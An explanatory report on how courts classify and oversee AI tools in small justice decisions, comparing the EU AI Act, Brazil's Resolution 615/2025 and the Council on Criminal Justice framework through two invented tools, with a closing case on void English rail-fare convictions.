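# Human oversight of AI in low-stakes justice decisions: sorting uses by risk, setting up review and writing guidelines

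## Small decisions in courts and what AI does in them

Courts and justice agencies make many decisions that attract no attention outside the case. For example, a clerk decides whether someone on a low income may bring a claim without paying the court fee. A court issues a payment order, which requires a debtor to pay a fixed sum unless they object in time. An authority imposes a standard fine for a minor breach. These decisions are low-stakes, meaning that little money, time or liberty appears to be at issue for the person concerned.

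Such decisions occur throughout the justice system. *AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025), a report for the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, divides a justice system into four parts: administrative justice (how the state treats people, for example over benefits or housing), criminal justice, civil justice and family justice. Payment orders fall under civil justice, and minor fines under criminal or administrative justice, depending on the country.

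Every decision involves clerical work. Someone has to register the filing, work out what kind of document it is, set a date, transcribe or translate what people said, draft the order and remove names before publication. Staff are often short of time for this work. In the survey behind Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), 59% of respondents from US state and local courts reported staff shortages in the past year, and respondents in every role ranked data entry as the most error-prone task in processing a case. Judges in Brazil issue an average of nine final judgments each per working day, according to the University of Oxford's *Brazil* (2026), a country profile of AI in justice.

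Courts may also try AI first in small cases. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), advise courts to run their pilots in payment orders, claims for fixed sums, hearings over small amounts, standardised administrative fines and employment claims where nobody disputes the amount, provided that all the evidence is documentary.

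### Four roles for AI

AI can take four roles in this work, and they differ in how much of the decision remains for a person.

The first is to handle ancillary administrative tasks, the usual name for court work that does not affect the outcome of an individual case. The standard example is anonymising judgments. Spain has a tool that replaces names, places and identity numbers in a document with hyphens. It is one of many tools in CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026).

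AI can also prepare material for a judge or clerk to work from, by summarising a file, transcribing a hearing, finding related case law or drafting a routine order. In the federal courts of Rio Grande do Norte, Brazil, the SAAJUS system extracts the data from a tax-foreclosure petition, prepares the initial order and sends the case for signature. The person who signs still has to make the decision, but starts from a finished text.

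Some systems go further and recommend an answer, such as grant or refuse. In low-complexity cases, prosecutors in Brazil's Federal District use LuminarIA, which checks the legal requirements and suggests a measure. Preparing and recommending are both decision support, which means the AI's output informs a decision that a person then makes. The reviewer is the judge, clerk or official who examines that output before or after it takes effect.

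Finally, AI can make the decision itself. In full automation, a decision takes effect without a person examining the case first. As of June 2026, CEPEJ knew of no fully automated decision process in justice that ran without any human supervision. Its catalogue relies mainly on what national contacts send in, so this is weaker evidence than a systematic search would give. Single steps can still run automatically. For example, Brazil's POTI searches bank accounts for the sum due in a tax case and transfers the blocked money to official accounts.

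Human oversight covers all the arrangements by which people direct, check, correct and stop an AI system, whichever role it has.

### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

A tool's role is separate from the technology it uses. POTI acts directly on people's money, yet the University of Oxford profile classes it as simple automation with no "intelligent" model.

A fixed-rule program applies conditions that a person wrote down. For example, it might propose granting a fee waiver if the applicant's monthly income is under one limit and their savings are under another. Such a program is "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Anyone who can read the rule can check it for mistakes, but a mistake affects every case the rule covers.

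Machine learning works from examples instead. Developers give a program, called a model, thousands of past applications and their outcomes, and an automatic process adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those outcomes. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it can be hard to state. The model also picks up patterns in the old decisions, including any consistent mistakes.

A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a written request. Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce new text, images or sound. A language model can process a rambling letter from an applicant, which a fixed-rule program cannot. It can also hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the file or the law. In 2024 a Brazilian judge signed a decision that a clerk had drafted with ChatGPT without telling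 him, and the final judgment contained false facts and invented case law. According to CEPEJ, courts can at best reduce hallucinations.

Adams Bhatti counts fixed-rule software as AI, but the Oxford profile sets it apart. The distinction is also unclear in practice, since the profile lists a program that transcribes hearings among the simple systems, although speech recognition today normally uses a trained model. When arranging oversight, it is safer to consider what a tool does to the case than whether it is called AI.

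### What the person in the case is entitled to

In Europe, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the basic right to a fair and public hearing, without undue delay, before an "independent and impartial tribunal" established by law. This means that somebody whom neither the government nor the other side controls must hear and decide the case. CEPEJ extends the idea to software by saying that AI output must never bind a judge, and that judges may opt out of receiving AI suggestions or depart from them without having to justify it.

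Under the same guarantee, a person who loses should be able to learn why. CEPEJ adds that the parties have a right to know which elements of a decision a generative AI system helped with. An explanation that only repeats a score would give an applicant little to respond to.

Article 14 prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, race, language or social origin. Trained models may repeat old patterns of discrimination at scale, and CEPEJ asks for periodic bias audits. Article 13 requires an authority that can remedy violations of Convention rights. For AI-assisted decisions, CEPEJ asks for human review and a specific procedure for challenging the result.

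CEPEJ's guidelines are advisory, unlike the Convention, which binds states. How far each guarantee applies to a small decision also depends on the decision and the country. The list is not unique to Europe, though. UNESCO's consultation draft of its court guidelines (2024) named fair trial, effective remedy, equality before the law and non-discrimination among the rights that careless use of AI may undermine. UNESCO published the final version in December 2025 as *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025).

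### How far courts use AI

The available surveys count different things, and the headline percentages are not comparable with one another.

In October 2025 CEPEJ asked contacts in 43 Council of Europe member states about generative AI in their courts. Thirty-three answered, and 46% of them, about fifteen, confirmed that courts used it, though a "yes" could mean use by a handful of judges or a national system. Among those confirming use, 74% named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% named tailored ones. These two percentages are best read as approximate, since neither matches a whole number out of fifteen. The most common uses were summarising documents and other editorial help, and no respondent mentioned using generative AI to make numerical estimates of legal outcomes.

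For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues invited a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges to take a survey in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. Legal research was the most common use. Because fewer than a quarter of the invited judges responded, the true share of users could be lower, if enthusiasts were more likely to respond, or higher, if judges were reluctant to admit use. Of the respondents, 45.5% said their court administration had offered no AI training.

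US state courts seem to be adopting AI more slowly, at least as institutions. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17% of 443 judges and court professionals surveyed in March and April 2025 said their court was using generative AI. In the successor survey, published by the Thomson Reuters Institute in August 2026, just over 10% of 116 respondents said their court had built AI tools into its operations, and another 17% said it planned to within a year. The question changed and the sample shrank by almost three quarters, so the lower figure is not evidence of a retreat. Only 2% of respondents used AI for scheduling, which many called labour-intensive. Yet an overwhelming majority already used AI in some way in their own work, mostly through public platforms such as ChatGPT.

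Brazil is further along, with 178 AI initiatives in its courts, according to the University of Oxford profile, which cites 2024 research by Brazil's National Council of Justice. Most are predictive or analytical, for example to classify cases or detect mass litigation. Nearly half of Brazilian courts reported some use of generative AI that year. European courts have been adding tools too. CEPEJ had catalogued 176 by June 2026, including 51 it added in 2025, 33 of which it classed as decision support. Uptake is uneven even for simple services. Nine EU member states have chatbots that help the public find information about the justice system, according to eucrim's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard*.

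UNESCO surveyed judicial operators between September 2023 and April 2024 and reported that 44% already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, ITU's notice for the session that launched the results, gives the sample as over 500 people in 96 countries. The 44% figure still circulates, but it is out of date, and it is not a rate for courts because UNESCO counts lawyers and prosecutors as judicial operators.

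Individuals have adopted AI faster than their institutions, so a review procedure that covers only the systems a court has bought will miss a clerk's unauthorised use of a chatbot, which CEPEJ calls "shadow AI". The surveys measure use rather than results, and none of the figures separates small cases from large ones. CEPEJ found that countries do not yet systematically collect data on how these tools affect justice, and it saw no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

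### Two invented tools, and the difference between stakes and risk

Two invented tools serve as examples for the questions that follow. Tool A labels each incoming filing by type, such as a new claim, a defence or a request for more time, and the label determines which queue the filing joins. Tool B recommends whether to grant a court-fee waiver. The closest real project to Tool B in CEPEJ's catalogue is Germany's StruKI, which includes AI-supported processing of legal aid applications, though CEPEJ's short description does not mention recommendations on the outcome.

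All figures for Tool B are invented. The tool handles 20,000 applications a year and recommends refusal in 20% of them. It is wrong in 4% of the grants and 4% of the refusals it recommends.

| Tool B recommends | Applications a year | Wrong recommendations | What happens if nobody corrects the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 16,000 | 640 | The court forgoes a fee that the applicant should have paid |
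| Refuse | 4,000 | 160 | An applicant who qualifies must pay or give up the case |
| Total | 20,000 | 800 | |

The equal error rates don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs. On these figures, 15,520 applicants qualify for a waiver, and Tool B would wrongly refuse about 1% of them. Another 4,480 do not qualify, and about 14% of those would get a waiver anyway. A court told only that the tool is "96% accurate" would not know either rate. The court must also decide what its staff should do with each recommendation and whether they can be relied on to notice the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough critical checking, makes that less certain.

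The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025 for NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*. The judges, all early adopters, reported using generative AI mainly on "lower-risk" tasks, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. In ordinary speech, that phrase could mean that little money is involved, that errors are rare, or that mistakes are easy to spot.

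The stakes of a decision are what the person stands to gain or lose in that case. Risk, for the purpose of oversight duties, is the class that a stated test, such as the one in the EU AI Act, assigns to a use of AI. High-risk uses carry stricter duties than low-risk ones. A low-stakes decision may still involve a high-risk use. A court that treats stakes and risk as the same may look at the size of the fee, conclude that Tool B is harmless, and never apply the test.

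## Tests that separate low-risk from high-risk uses

Three published tests for classing a use of AI as low-risk or high-risk are detailed enough for a court to follow step by step. The EU AI Act is a law covering many sectors, including the courts. Brazil's National Council of Justice sets rules for that country's courts in *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025). In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) is a voluntary framework for police, courts, prisons and community organisations. The three tests sometimes put the same tool in different classes.

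### The EU AI Act

A court tool usually becomes high-risk under the Act through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Point 8(a), on the administration of justice, covers AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, contains detailed advice on point 8(a). The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Such guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court that wants to rely on an example in the draft should first check whether a final text exists and still contains it.

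The provider classifies the system, and must do so before selling it or putting it into service. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies or uses it under their own name. A court that builds its own tool is therefore a provider. Under the draft, a provider could take the questions in this order:

1. Is the tool an AI system? The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce an output. Fixed-rule programs will usually fall outside, so a version of Tool B built that way might not come under the Act at all.
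2. What is the tool for? The instructions, sales material and technical documents together settle its purpose. If they present the product as suitable for almost any task, a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses will not keep it out of the high-risk class.
3. Will a judicial authority use it, or someone acting on that authority's instructions? Courts count, and court-appointed experts may count too. Bodies that only manage the courts do not, and neither do the parties' lawyers. Arbitrators and similar bodies count if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.
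4. Will it assist with judicial work? Help with interpreting facts and law is enough, and so is help with applying the law. Merely retrieving documents is not enough, but drawing legal conclusions from them is. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, leaves out purely ancillary administrative tasks.
5. Does it profile people? A tool on the list that profiles people is always high-risk.
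6. If it does not, does it meet one of the four conditions of the filter, the exemption in Article 6(3)?
7. Does it work as part of a larger system? If the combined output materially influences a decision, the provider must classify the whole system, and an exemption for one module does not help.

A tool excluded by the third or fourth question may still fall under another entry in Annex III, such as those on essential public benefits or law enforcement.

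### The four filter conditions

The filter is for listed tools that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A tool needs to meet only one of the conditions. The European Commission does not allow a separate assessment of how much harm the tool might do, and it wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Condition (a) covers narrow procedural tasks. Recital 53 gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. Tool A sorts documents into categories, so it should qualify. It would probably lose the exemption if the vendor added a score or a label such as "useful" or "less useful" to each filing, since its output would then include a value judgement about material that matters to the decision. Flagging incomplete forms so that staff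 can return them could still count as procedural.

Under condition (b), a tool may improve the result of work that a person has already completed. It may only refine that result, for example by making the wording clearer. A tool that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify. The changes should not affect the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned.

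Condition (c) covers tools that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. For example, a court could use such a tool to compare completed fee-waiver decisions and flag any that seem inconsistent with the others. This condition allows a tool more influence than the other conditions do, because a flag may lead somebody to change the original decision. The original assessment must therefore be complete before the tool runs, and the tool must not propose a new outcome. A person must then review the case properly, considering the material behind the original decision as well as the flag.

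Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files. The tool may supply general information but not an evaluation of the case. Software that shows a clerk the legal provisions on fee waivers could be preparatory, but Tool B could not, because it recommends an outcome for a particular applicant.

A use that involves profiling cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The evaluation must involve prediction, assessment or judgement, so merely grouping people by age is not necessarily profiling. Using a model to predict from an applicant's spending whether they could afford a court fee would probably count as profiling.

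### Recording an exemption, and when the rules start

A provider who relies on the filter must document the assessment before releasing the tool. The European Commission expects the record to contain:

- the tool's intended purpose;
- the reason it falls within Annex III;
- the filter condition that applies, and why;
- the reason the tool does not profile people.

The draft also includes a duty to register the exempted system in an EU database, and encourages organisations buying AI to check the entry. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the 2026 amendments to the Act changed a registration requirement, so a provider should check the current wording of Article 6(4).

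Providers who classify their own products have an incentive to find an exemption. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, order corrections and penalise a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A court would do better to ask for the provider's written assessment before it signs the contract. It must also be careful about new uses of an exempt tool because, under European Commission guidance, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. This could happen if a court began using Tool A to recommend which claims to reject.

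The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms the new date. The delay was due to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new date is fixed regardless of when the standards arrive, so courts should not plan on another extension.

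A high-risk system already in service before the rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But if the system is meant for public authorities, its providers and deployers (the organisations that use it) must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, according to the European Commission. A court that chooses a tool in 2026 may well still be using it then.

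### Brazil's Resolution 615/2025

In Brazil the court that develops or buys a tool classifies it. The National Council of Justice adopted the resolution in March 2025 to replace rules from 2020, partly because those rules dated from before the spread of generative AI. Courts had twelve months from publication to bring existing projects into line. A court could apply the test as follows:

1. Check the use against the four prohibitions in Article 10.
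2. Compare it with the high-risk and low-risk purposes in the annex, as Article 11 requires.
3. Consider the factors in Article 9: the possible impact on fundamental rights, the model's complexity, its financial sustainability, its intended and potential uses, and the amount of sensitive data.
4. Publish the assessment on Sinapses, the judiciary's platform for storing, testing and auditing AI models, before making the tool available on the shared national platform.
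5. Review a low-risk tool periodically, in case the technology or its setting has changed.

The court should preferably do this during testing and approval, but it can wait until internal deployment begins if the tool is low-risk. A national AI committee can change the class of any tool, on its own initiative or on request. It must also review the list of high-risk purposes at least once a year.

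Article 10 bars courts from developing or using tools that:

- do not allow human review of the data and proposed results, or leave the user unable to change a result;
- assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending, as part of the justification for a judicial decision;
- rank people by behaviour, social status or personal traits to judge the plausibility of their rights or testimony;
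- use biometric patterns to recognise emotions.

The article makes no exception for small sums. The prohibition would apply to Tool B if the clerk could not change its recommendation, or if it used an applicant's social status to rate how believable their application was.

For uses that are not prohibited, the annex lists five high-risk purposes and eight low-risk ones. Comparing each high-risk purpose with a similar one that is not high-risk shows the boundary most clearly.

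| High-risk purpose in Brazil | Similar purpose outside the high-risk class |
|---|---|
| Identifying profiles and behaviour patterns of people or groups | Management reports and legal analytics that make no moral judgement about profiles or behaviour |
| Assessing evidence in contested cases | Summarising documents and extracting information under human supervision |
| Interpreting facts as crimes or infractions | Routine tasks in carrying out criminal penalties |
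| Reaching conclusive judgments on how the law applies to specific facts, including the amount of damages | Producing supporting text for a judicial act that the judge supervises and finalises |
| Using facial or other biometric identification to monitor behaviour | Confirming the identity of one specific person |

The low-risk list also includes transcription with a final human review, anonymisation, statistics for judicial policy, and formatting finished work without changing its substance. Preparatory tasks are on the list too, even when they serve a high-risk activity.

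Tool A matches the low-risk entry for classifying data and processes, provided that a human supervises it. Tool B is harder to place because a recommendation to refuse a waiver looks like a judgment on how the law applies to specific facts, but a vendor could argue that it is only supporting material, since the clerk makes the decision. The annex has no rule for tools that seem to fit both lists. The court would have to justify its choice, and the national committee could overrule it.

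### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The Council on Criminal Justice asks agencies to define the problem and check their readiness before they classify any system. The team that does the classification should include an operational leader, a legal expert and people who will use the tool. For systems in the higher class, which the Council calls substantial-risk, the team also needs a sector specialist and community representatives, plus a technical expert if the system is complex.

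The team begins with a screen for prohibited uses:

1. Does the system make autonomous decisions about liberty, such as detention, without the possibility of substantial human review?
2. Does it remove or weaken a person's right to contest or appeal a decision?
3. Does it circumvent legal or constitutional protections, such as due process?
4. Does it track individuals engaged in lawful, constitutionally protected activities, or discourage a group from taking part in them?
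5. Does it select people by protected characteristics, such as race or religion, and create unjustified discriminatory effects?
6. Does it systematically undermine human dignity, for example by publicly shaming people?

After a "yes", the agency can still redesign the system, add procedural or technical safeguards, or deploy it differently, whereas a "yes" under Brazil's Article 10 is final. The agency may proceed only if it can document that it has fully mitigated the risk or removed the feature that caused the problem. Otherwise the use counts as prohibited.

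Next, the team considers how easy the system is to interpret. An opaque system may deserve a higher class because staff will find its errors harder to detect. The team also compares the system with the current process, since using AI in a high-stakes setting does not automatically make that setting riskier. It then answers eight risk questions:

1. Does the system influence decisions such as stops, arrests, charges, bail, sentences or parole?
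2. Does it implicate legal rights, such as the right to counsel or freedom from discrimination?
3. Does it involve surveillance or monitoring of individuals?
4. Does it process sensitive personal data?
5. Could it have an unjustified disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral does disproportionate harm to one group?
6. Does it directly affect access to programmes, services or due process?
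7. Could errors result in wrongful detention or violations of rights?
8. Does it limit people's ability to contest decisions?

A "yes" to any of the eight questions makes a system "likely" substantial risk, and a "no" to all eight makes it "likely" low risk. An accompanying table adds that errors in a low-risk system should cause minimal harm and be easy to correct. The Council uses two classes, whereas the National Center for State Courts sorts uses into four tiers. The Council deliberately sets its threshold low, suggesting that levels 4 to 10 on a ten-point scale could count as substantial risk.

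The Council wrote the questions for criminal justice, but they can be tried on other court tools. Tool B would probably be substantial risk, since it handles people's financial details and affects whether they can afford to bring a claim. Tool A is harder to classify. It only sorts filings, but filings often contain medical, family or financial information, and the framework's glossary does not define "sensitive personal data". On a broad reading of that term, almost any tool that processes court documents would be substantial risk. The Council leaves room for judgement, describing its questions as "illustrative guides, not inflexible decision trees".

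It also asks agencies to rate the system's opportunity, meaning its potential benefit. The team looks at the expected improvement in performance, the quality of the evidence, support from users and the community, and cost-effectiveness. It should compare the system with the best alternative use of the same resources. The two ratings together give the recommended course:

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
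|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Careful implementation: use all the baseline and enhanced safeguards, with written approval from the head of the agency | Generally avoid: consider alternatives without AI first |
| Low risk | Standard deployment: use the baseline safeguards | Evaluate: analyse costs and benefits, then use the baseline safeguards if going ahead |

Neither the EU filter nor Brazil's annex includes a similar check on whether a tool is worth having. Tool B would speed up processing, which would help the court and might help applicants, but on the invented figures it would wrongly recommend refusing 160 people a year. The Council on Criminal Justice gives less weight to efficiency gains for an organisation when individuals bear the risks. This check could therefore put Tool B under "generally avoid" unless a pilot showed better or quicker outcomes for applicants.

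The team records its reasoning in a classification memo, which a designated official should approve before procurement begins.

### Whether human involvement can lower the class

Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, giving a person the final say does not change a tool's risk class, because human review changes neither the tool's purpose nor the area in which it operates. Human oversight, which vendors often stress, is one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

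Under the draft, providers can use the human role as evidence of what the tool itself does. If a clerk does the whole assessment and the software only puts documents in order, that division of work helps show that the software's task is preparatory. But having a clerk check every recommendation from Tool B does not make the recommendation preparatory. The provider would have to remove the recommendation to move Tool B into the lower class.

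Brazil gives human involvement more weight. Six of the eight low-risk purposes in the National Council of Justice's annex carry a condition about human involvement, such as supervision, final review by a responsible person, or a ban on replacing human evaluation. The two systems differ most clearly over drafting. The European Commission treats a tool that drafts decisions on small claims from the case data as high-risk, with no exemption. Under the Brazilian annex, producing supporting text for a judicial act is low-risk if the judge supervises the work and finalises the document based on their own instructions.

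In Brazil, a drafting tool is still high-risk if it reaches a conclusive judgment on the facts and law. The low-risk entry seems to fit when the judge decides to refuse a request and tells the tool to write up the reasons. A tool that reads the file and produces a complete refusal has arguably reached the judgment itself. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as when a judge gives a one-line instruction and the tool supplies most of the reasoning.

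There is a reasonable case for Brazil's approach. How risky a draft is depends partly on how the judge uses it, and the court classifying the tool is better placed than a vendor to know that. Strict duties for every drafting aid might also push staff to use public chatbots, which the court cannot supervise. And courts must still monitor and periodically review the tools they label low-risk.

A promise of human review is easy to make and hard to verify in advance. If it were enough to lower a tool's risk class, a vendor could avoid the stricter duties by adding "the judge must check every draft" to the manual, even for the tools that depend most on good review. Automation bias makes this a practical concern. When the Brazilian judge signed his clerk's ChatGPT draft in 2024, the signature alone would have suggested that he had finalised the text, but he did not know about the tool and so could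 not have supervised its use.

The Council on Criminal Justice is closer to the EU on this point. None of its eight risk questions is about whether a person checks the output, and it recommends that human supervisors keep ultimate authority over systems of every class. But its screen, like the Brazilian rules, can prohibit a system that leaves no room for human review.

For a court writing its own policy, the EU approach is the safer starting point. The court first classifies the tool by what it contributes to the decision, then decides what the reviewer should do. Wrongly labeling a tool high-risk means extra work and perhaps delay, but a court that wrongly labels one low-risk because a reviewer is present may drop the checks that would have shown the reviewer was missing errors.

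### What each test takes into account

None of the three tests sets a sum of money below which a use becomes low-risk. Only the Council on Criminal Justice explicitly requires that errors be easy to correct for a use to count as low-risk. Under the AI Act, a tool's risk class would stay the same even if the court refunded every wrongly charged fee within a day.

| | EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | Brazil's National Council of Justice | Council on Criminal Justice |
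|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | The provider | The court that develops or buys the tool | A team within the agency |
| Purpose | Decisive: is the intended use on the list, and does a filter condition apply? | Central: which purpose in the annex does the tool match? | Relevant through the decisions the tool influences |
| Effect on rights | Presumed for listed uses, with no separate assessment of harm | One of the factors in Article 9 | The subject of several risk questions |
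| Reversibility | Not a criterion | Not a listed factor, but a result the user cannot change is prohibited | Low risk requires errors to be easy to correct |
| Data | Using personal data to profile people rules out an exemption | The amount of sensitive data is a factor, and some biometric uses are high-risk or prohibited | Processing sensitive personal data points to substantial risk |
| Human role | Does not lower the class, but can help to show that the tool's task is minor | A condition of six low-risk purposes | Not among the risk questions, but its absence can lead to prohibition |

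## Why a small case can be a high-risk use

The European Commission's draft guidelines give systems that draft small-claims decisions or payment orders as an example of high-risk AI. The example covers claims below a set value, undisputed debts, and systems that work from structured case data and legal templates. None of the four filter conditions can exempt such a system, because its output is so close to the final decision and influences it so much.

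CEPEJ recommends payment orders and small fixed sums for early AI pilots. A court can reasonably start with payment orders and still have to treat the tool as high-risk, because the risk classification determines which duties apply.

### The line between clerical and judicial work

The draft includes about fifteen examples of court tools. These are the ones closest to routine work, with the change that could alter the answer in each case:

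| What the tool does | Class in the draft | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders | High-risk, no exemption | Already high-risk |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the list | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
| Assigns cases by specialisation, workload and holidays | Outside the list | Assessing jurisdiction, or whether the case needs a panel or a public hearing |
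| Checks that court fees have arrived | Outside the list | No example given |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside the list | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
| Sorts claims by type | On the list, but exempt | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
| Groups similar cases by their facts | On the list, but can be exempt | Adding suggested text for the decision |

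The European Commission looks for a direct link between the tool and judicial reasoning in an individual case, regardless of the size of the claim. A tool that drafts payment orders has that link even when the debtor never replies, because somebody must still decide whether the claim meets the legal conditions for an order.

Assigning cases by workload determines who will hear a case and doesn't affect how it should be decided. Checking whether a fee has arrived only requires consulting a record. But whether the court has jurisdiction is a legal question about the case itself, so a tool that assesses it is doing judicial work.

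Sorting claims comes closer to being a high-risk use. To label a claim as a contract or inheritance dispute, a system has to read the facts, which could in principle count as interpreting them. Sorting is exempt because the task is narrow or preparatory. Recommending whether a claim is admissible is not exempt, even if court staff review the recommendation later, because an inadmissible claim fails without anyone considering its merits. Purely technical checks are still allowed under the exemption.

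The reasoning on transcription is harder to accept. The European Commission acknowledges that a transcript may become evidence and that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights, but it keeps the tool off the high-risk list because its purpose is only technical. The classification therefore reflects a tool's purpose and is a poor guide to how much damage its mistakes could do.

The chronology example is also open to doubt. If two witnesses give different dates for the same phone call, the tool must either show both or choose one, and choosing one is an evaluation. A court buying such a tool should find out which it does.

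### Tools A and B under each framework

Tool A closely resembles the example of sorting claims by type, so it should be exempt under the AI Act. Tool B is probably high-risk, but that depends on who decides fee waivers. The European Commission follows EU case law in treating a body as a judicial authority only while it performs judicial functions. Point 8(a) therefore fits well if a judge decides the waiver as part of a case, but less well if an administrative office or a clerk using administrative powers decides it.

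In that situation the provider would also have to check point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. A fee waiver resembles such a benefit because it is means-tested help from the state, but it is not clearly one. If either entry applies, Tool B is high-risk, because the filter cannot exempt a tool that recommends an outcome for a particular person.

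A fixed-rule version of Tool B would usually fall outside the Act but could still come under the Council on Criminal Justice framework. The framework's user guide treats any automated system whose recommendations influence decisions as AI, and excludes only basic technology such as spreadsheets and databases. The glossary defines AI more narrowly, so it is arguable whether the framework would apply.

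A fourth framework, from JUSTICE, does not sort tools into risk classes. In it, Adams Bhatti proposes that any use of AI should clearly aim to improve access to justice, the fairness and lawfulness of decisions, or openness to scrutiny. Everyone involved would also have to look for risks to the rule of law and human rights, and pause, redesign or stop the project if they found significant ones.

| | Tool A: sorts filings | Tool B: recommends on fee waivers |
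|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | Exempt | High-risk if a judicial authority uses it in a judicial function; otherwise depends on point 5(a) |
| Brazil's National Council of Justice | Low-risk if a person supervises it | Arguable: a judgment on specific facts, or supporting material for the clerk |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Low risk, unless the filings count as sensitive personal data | Substantial risk |
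| Adams Bhatti | No class; acceptable if faster sorting helps people get their cases heard | No class; quicker waivers help access, but wrong refusals damage it |

The tests give different results for Tool A because the AI Act bases a sorting tool's risk on its influence on the decision, while the Council on Criminal Justice also considers what personal information the tool handles. For Tool B, they differ mainly on whether the recommendation counts as mere support because the clerk has the final say. A court must follow whichever test binds it, but it can use a stricter result from another test to find a problem that its own test leaves out.

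The Council on Criminal Justice counts a system as low risk only if it does not affect procedural or substantive legal rights, so very few decisions about a person's case would qualify. A payment order affects these rights because it creates a duty to pay. A minor fine does too, since an error would punish somebody who broke no rule. Extending a deadline affects due process, and even a hearing date can do so if it leaves someone too little time to prepare. The remaining low-risk uses are tasks that concern no particular case, such as allocating courtrooms or counting filings.

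That makes the higher class very broad. It would include both Tool B and a system that recommends keeping people in jail before trial, and both would need the same full set of safeguards. An agency with several such systems would need its own way of deciding which to examine first.

### The void rail-fare convictions in England

A legal mistake in rail-fare prosecutions, unrelated to AI, shows how far an error can spread through small cases.

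In England and Wales, the single justice procedure allows one magistrate, instead of the usual minimum of two, to try a minor charge on the papers, without a hearing. The offence must not carry a prison sentence, and an individual defendant must be at least 18. The court must be satisfied that the prosecutor has served the papers on the defendant by post or another method the rules allow. The procedure is not available if the defendant replies in time to plead not guilty or ask for an ordinary hearing, but the court may convict someone who never replies.

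Train companies may prosecute in this way only for offences listed in a 2016 order. The list includes breaches of railway byelaws but not failing to produce a ticket under section 5(1) of the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which carries a maximum fine of £500. Several companies used the procedure for that offence anyway, over several years.

The Chief Magistrate ruled on six test cases on 15 August 2024. Goldspring (2024), in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie*, held that the companies had no power to bring the charges in this way and that a single magistrate had no power to try them. He declared the cases void from the start and noted that the same issue applied to over 74,000 others.

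The final number was lower. *A report to the Secretary of State for Transport*, by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, puts it at just over 59,000 convictions. The UK government's *ORR independent review of train operator revenue protection practices government response* also gives a figure of about 59,000. Northern alone brought 28,631 of the prosecutions between August 2020 and May 2024, or about 21 a day, according to ITV News' *28,000 rail fare evasion prosecutions brought by Northern and Transpennine quashed* (2024). The Chief Magistrate voided all of Northern's prosecutions, along with 41 brought by TransPennine Express, in a two-minute hearing.

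Northern itself raised the question with the transport department in early 2024, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Annex B timeline*. By then magistrates had been convicting people on these charges for years. A magistrate had to consider each case before convicting, and anyone who compared the offence charged with the list in the order could have seen the fault. But City, University of London's *Northern Trains Ltd v Ballington*, a blog post on the ruling, links the case to wider concern that the law on ticketless travel is confusing and that those who enforce it lack clear policies.

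Goldspring remarked that some of the 59,000 defendants whose convictions were void would undoubtedly have been guilty if the companies had used the normal route. The Office of Rail and Road describes the fault as a procedural error by the companies, not a fundamental problem with the case for prosecution, but it also says the episode raised concerns about oversight in both the companies and the courts.

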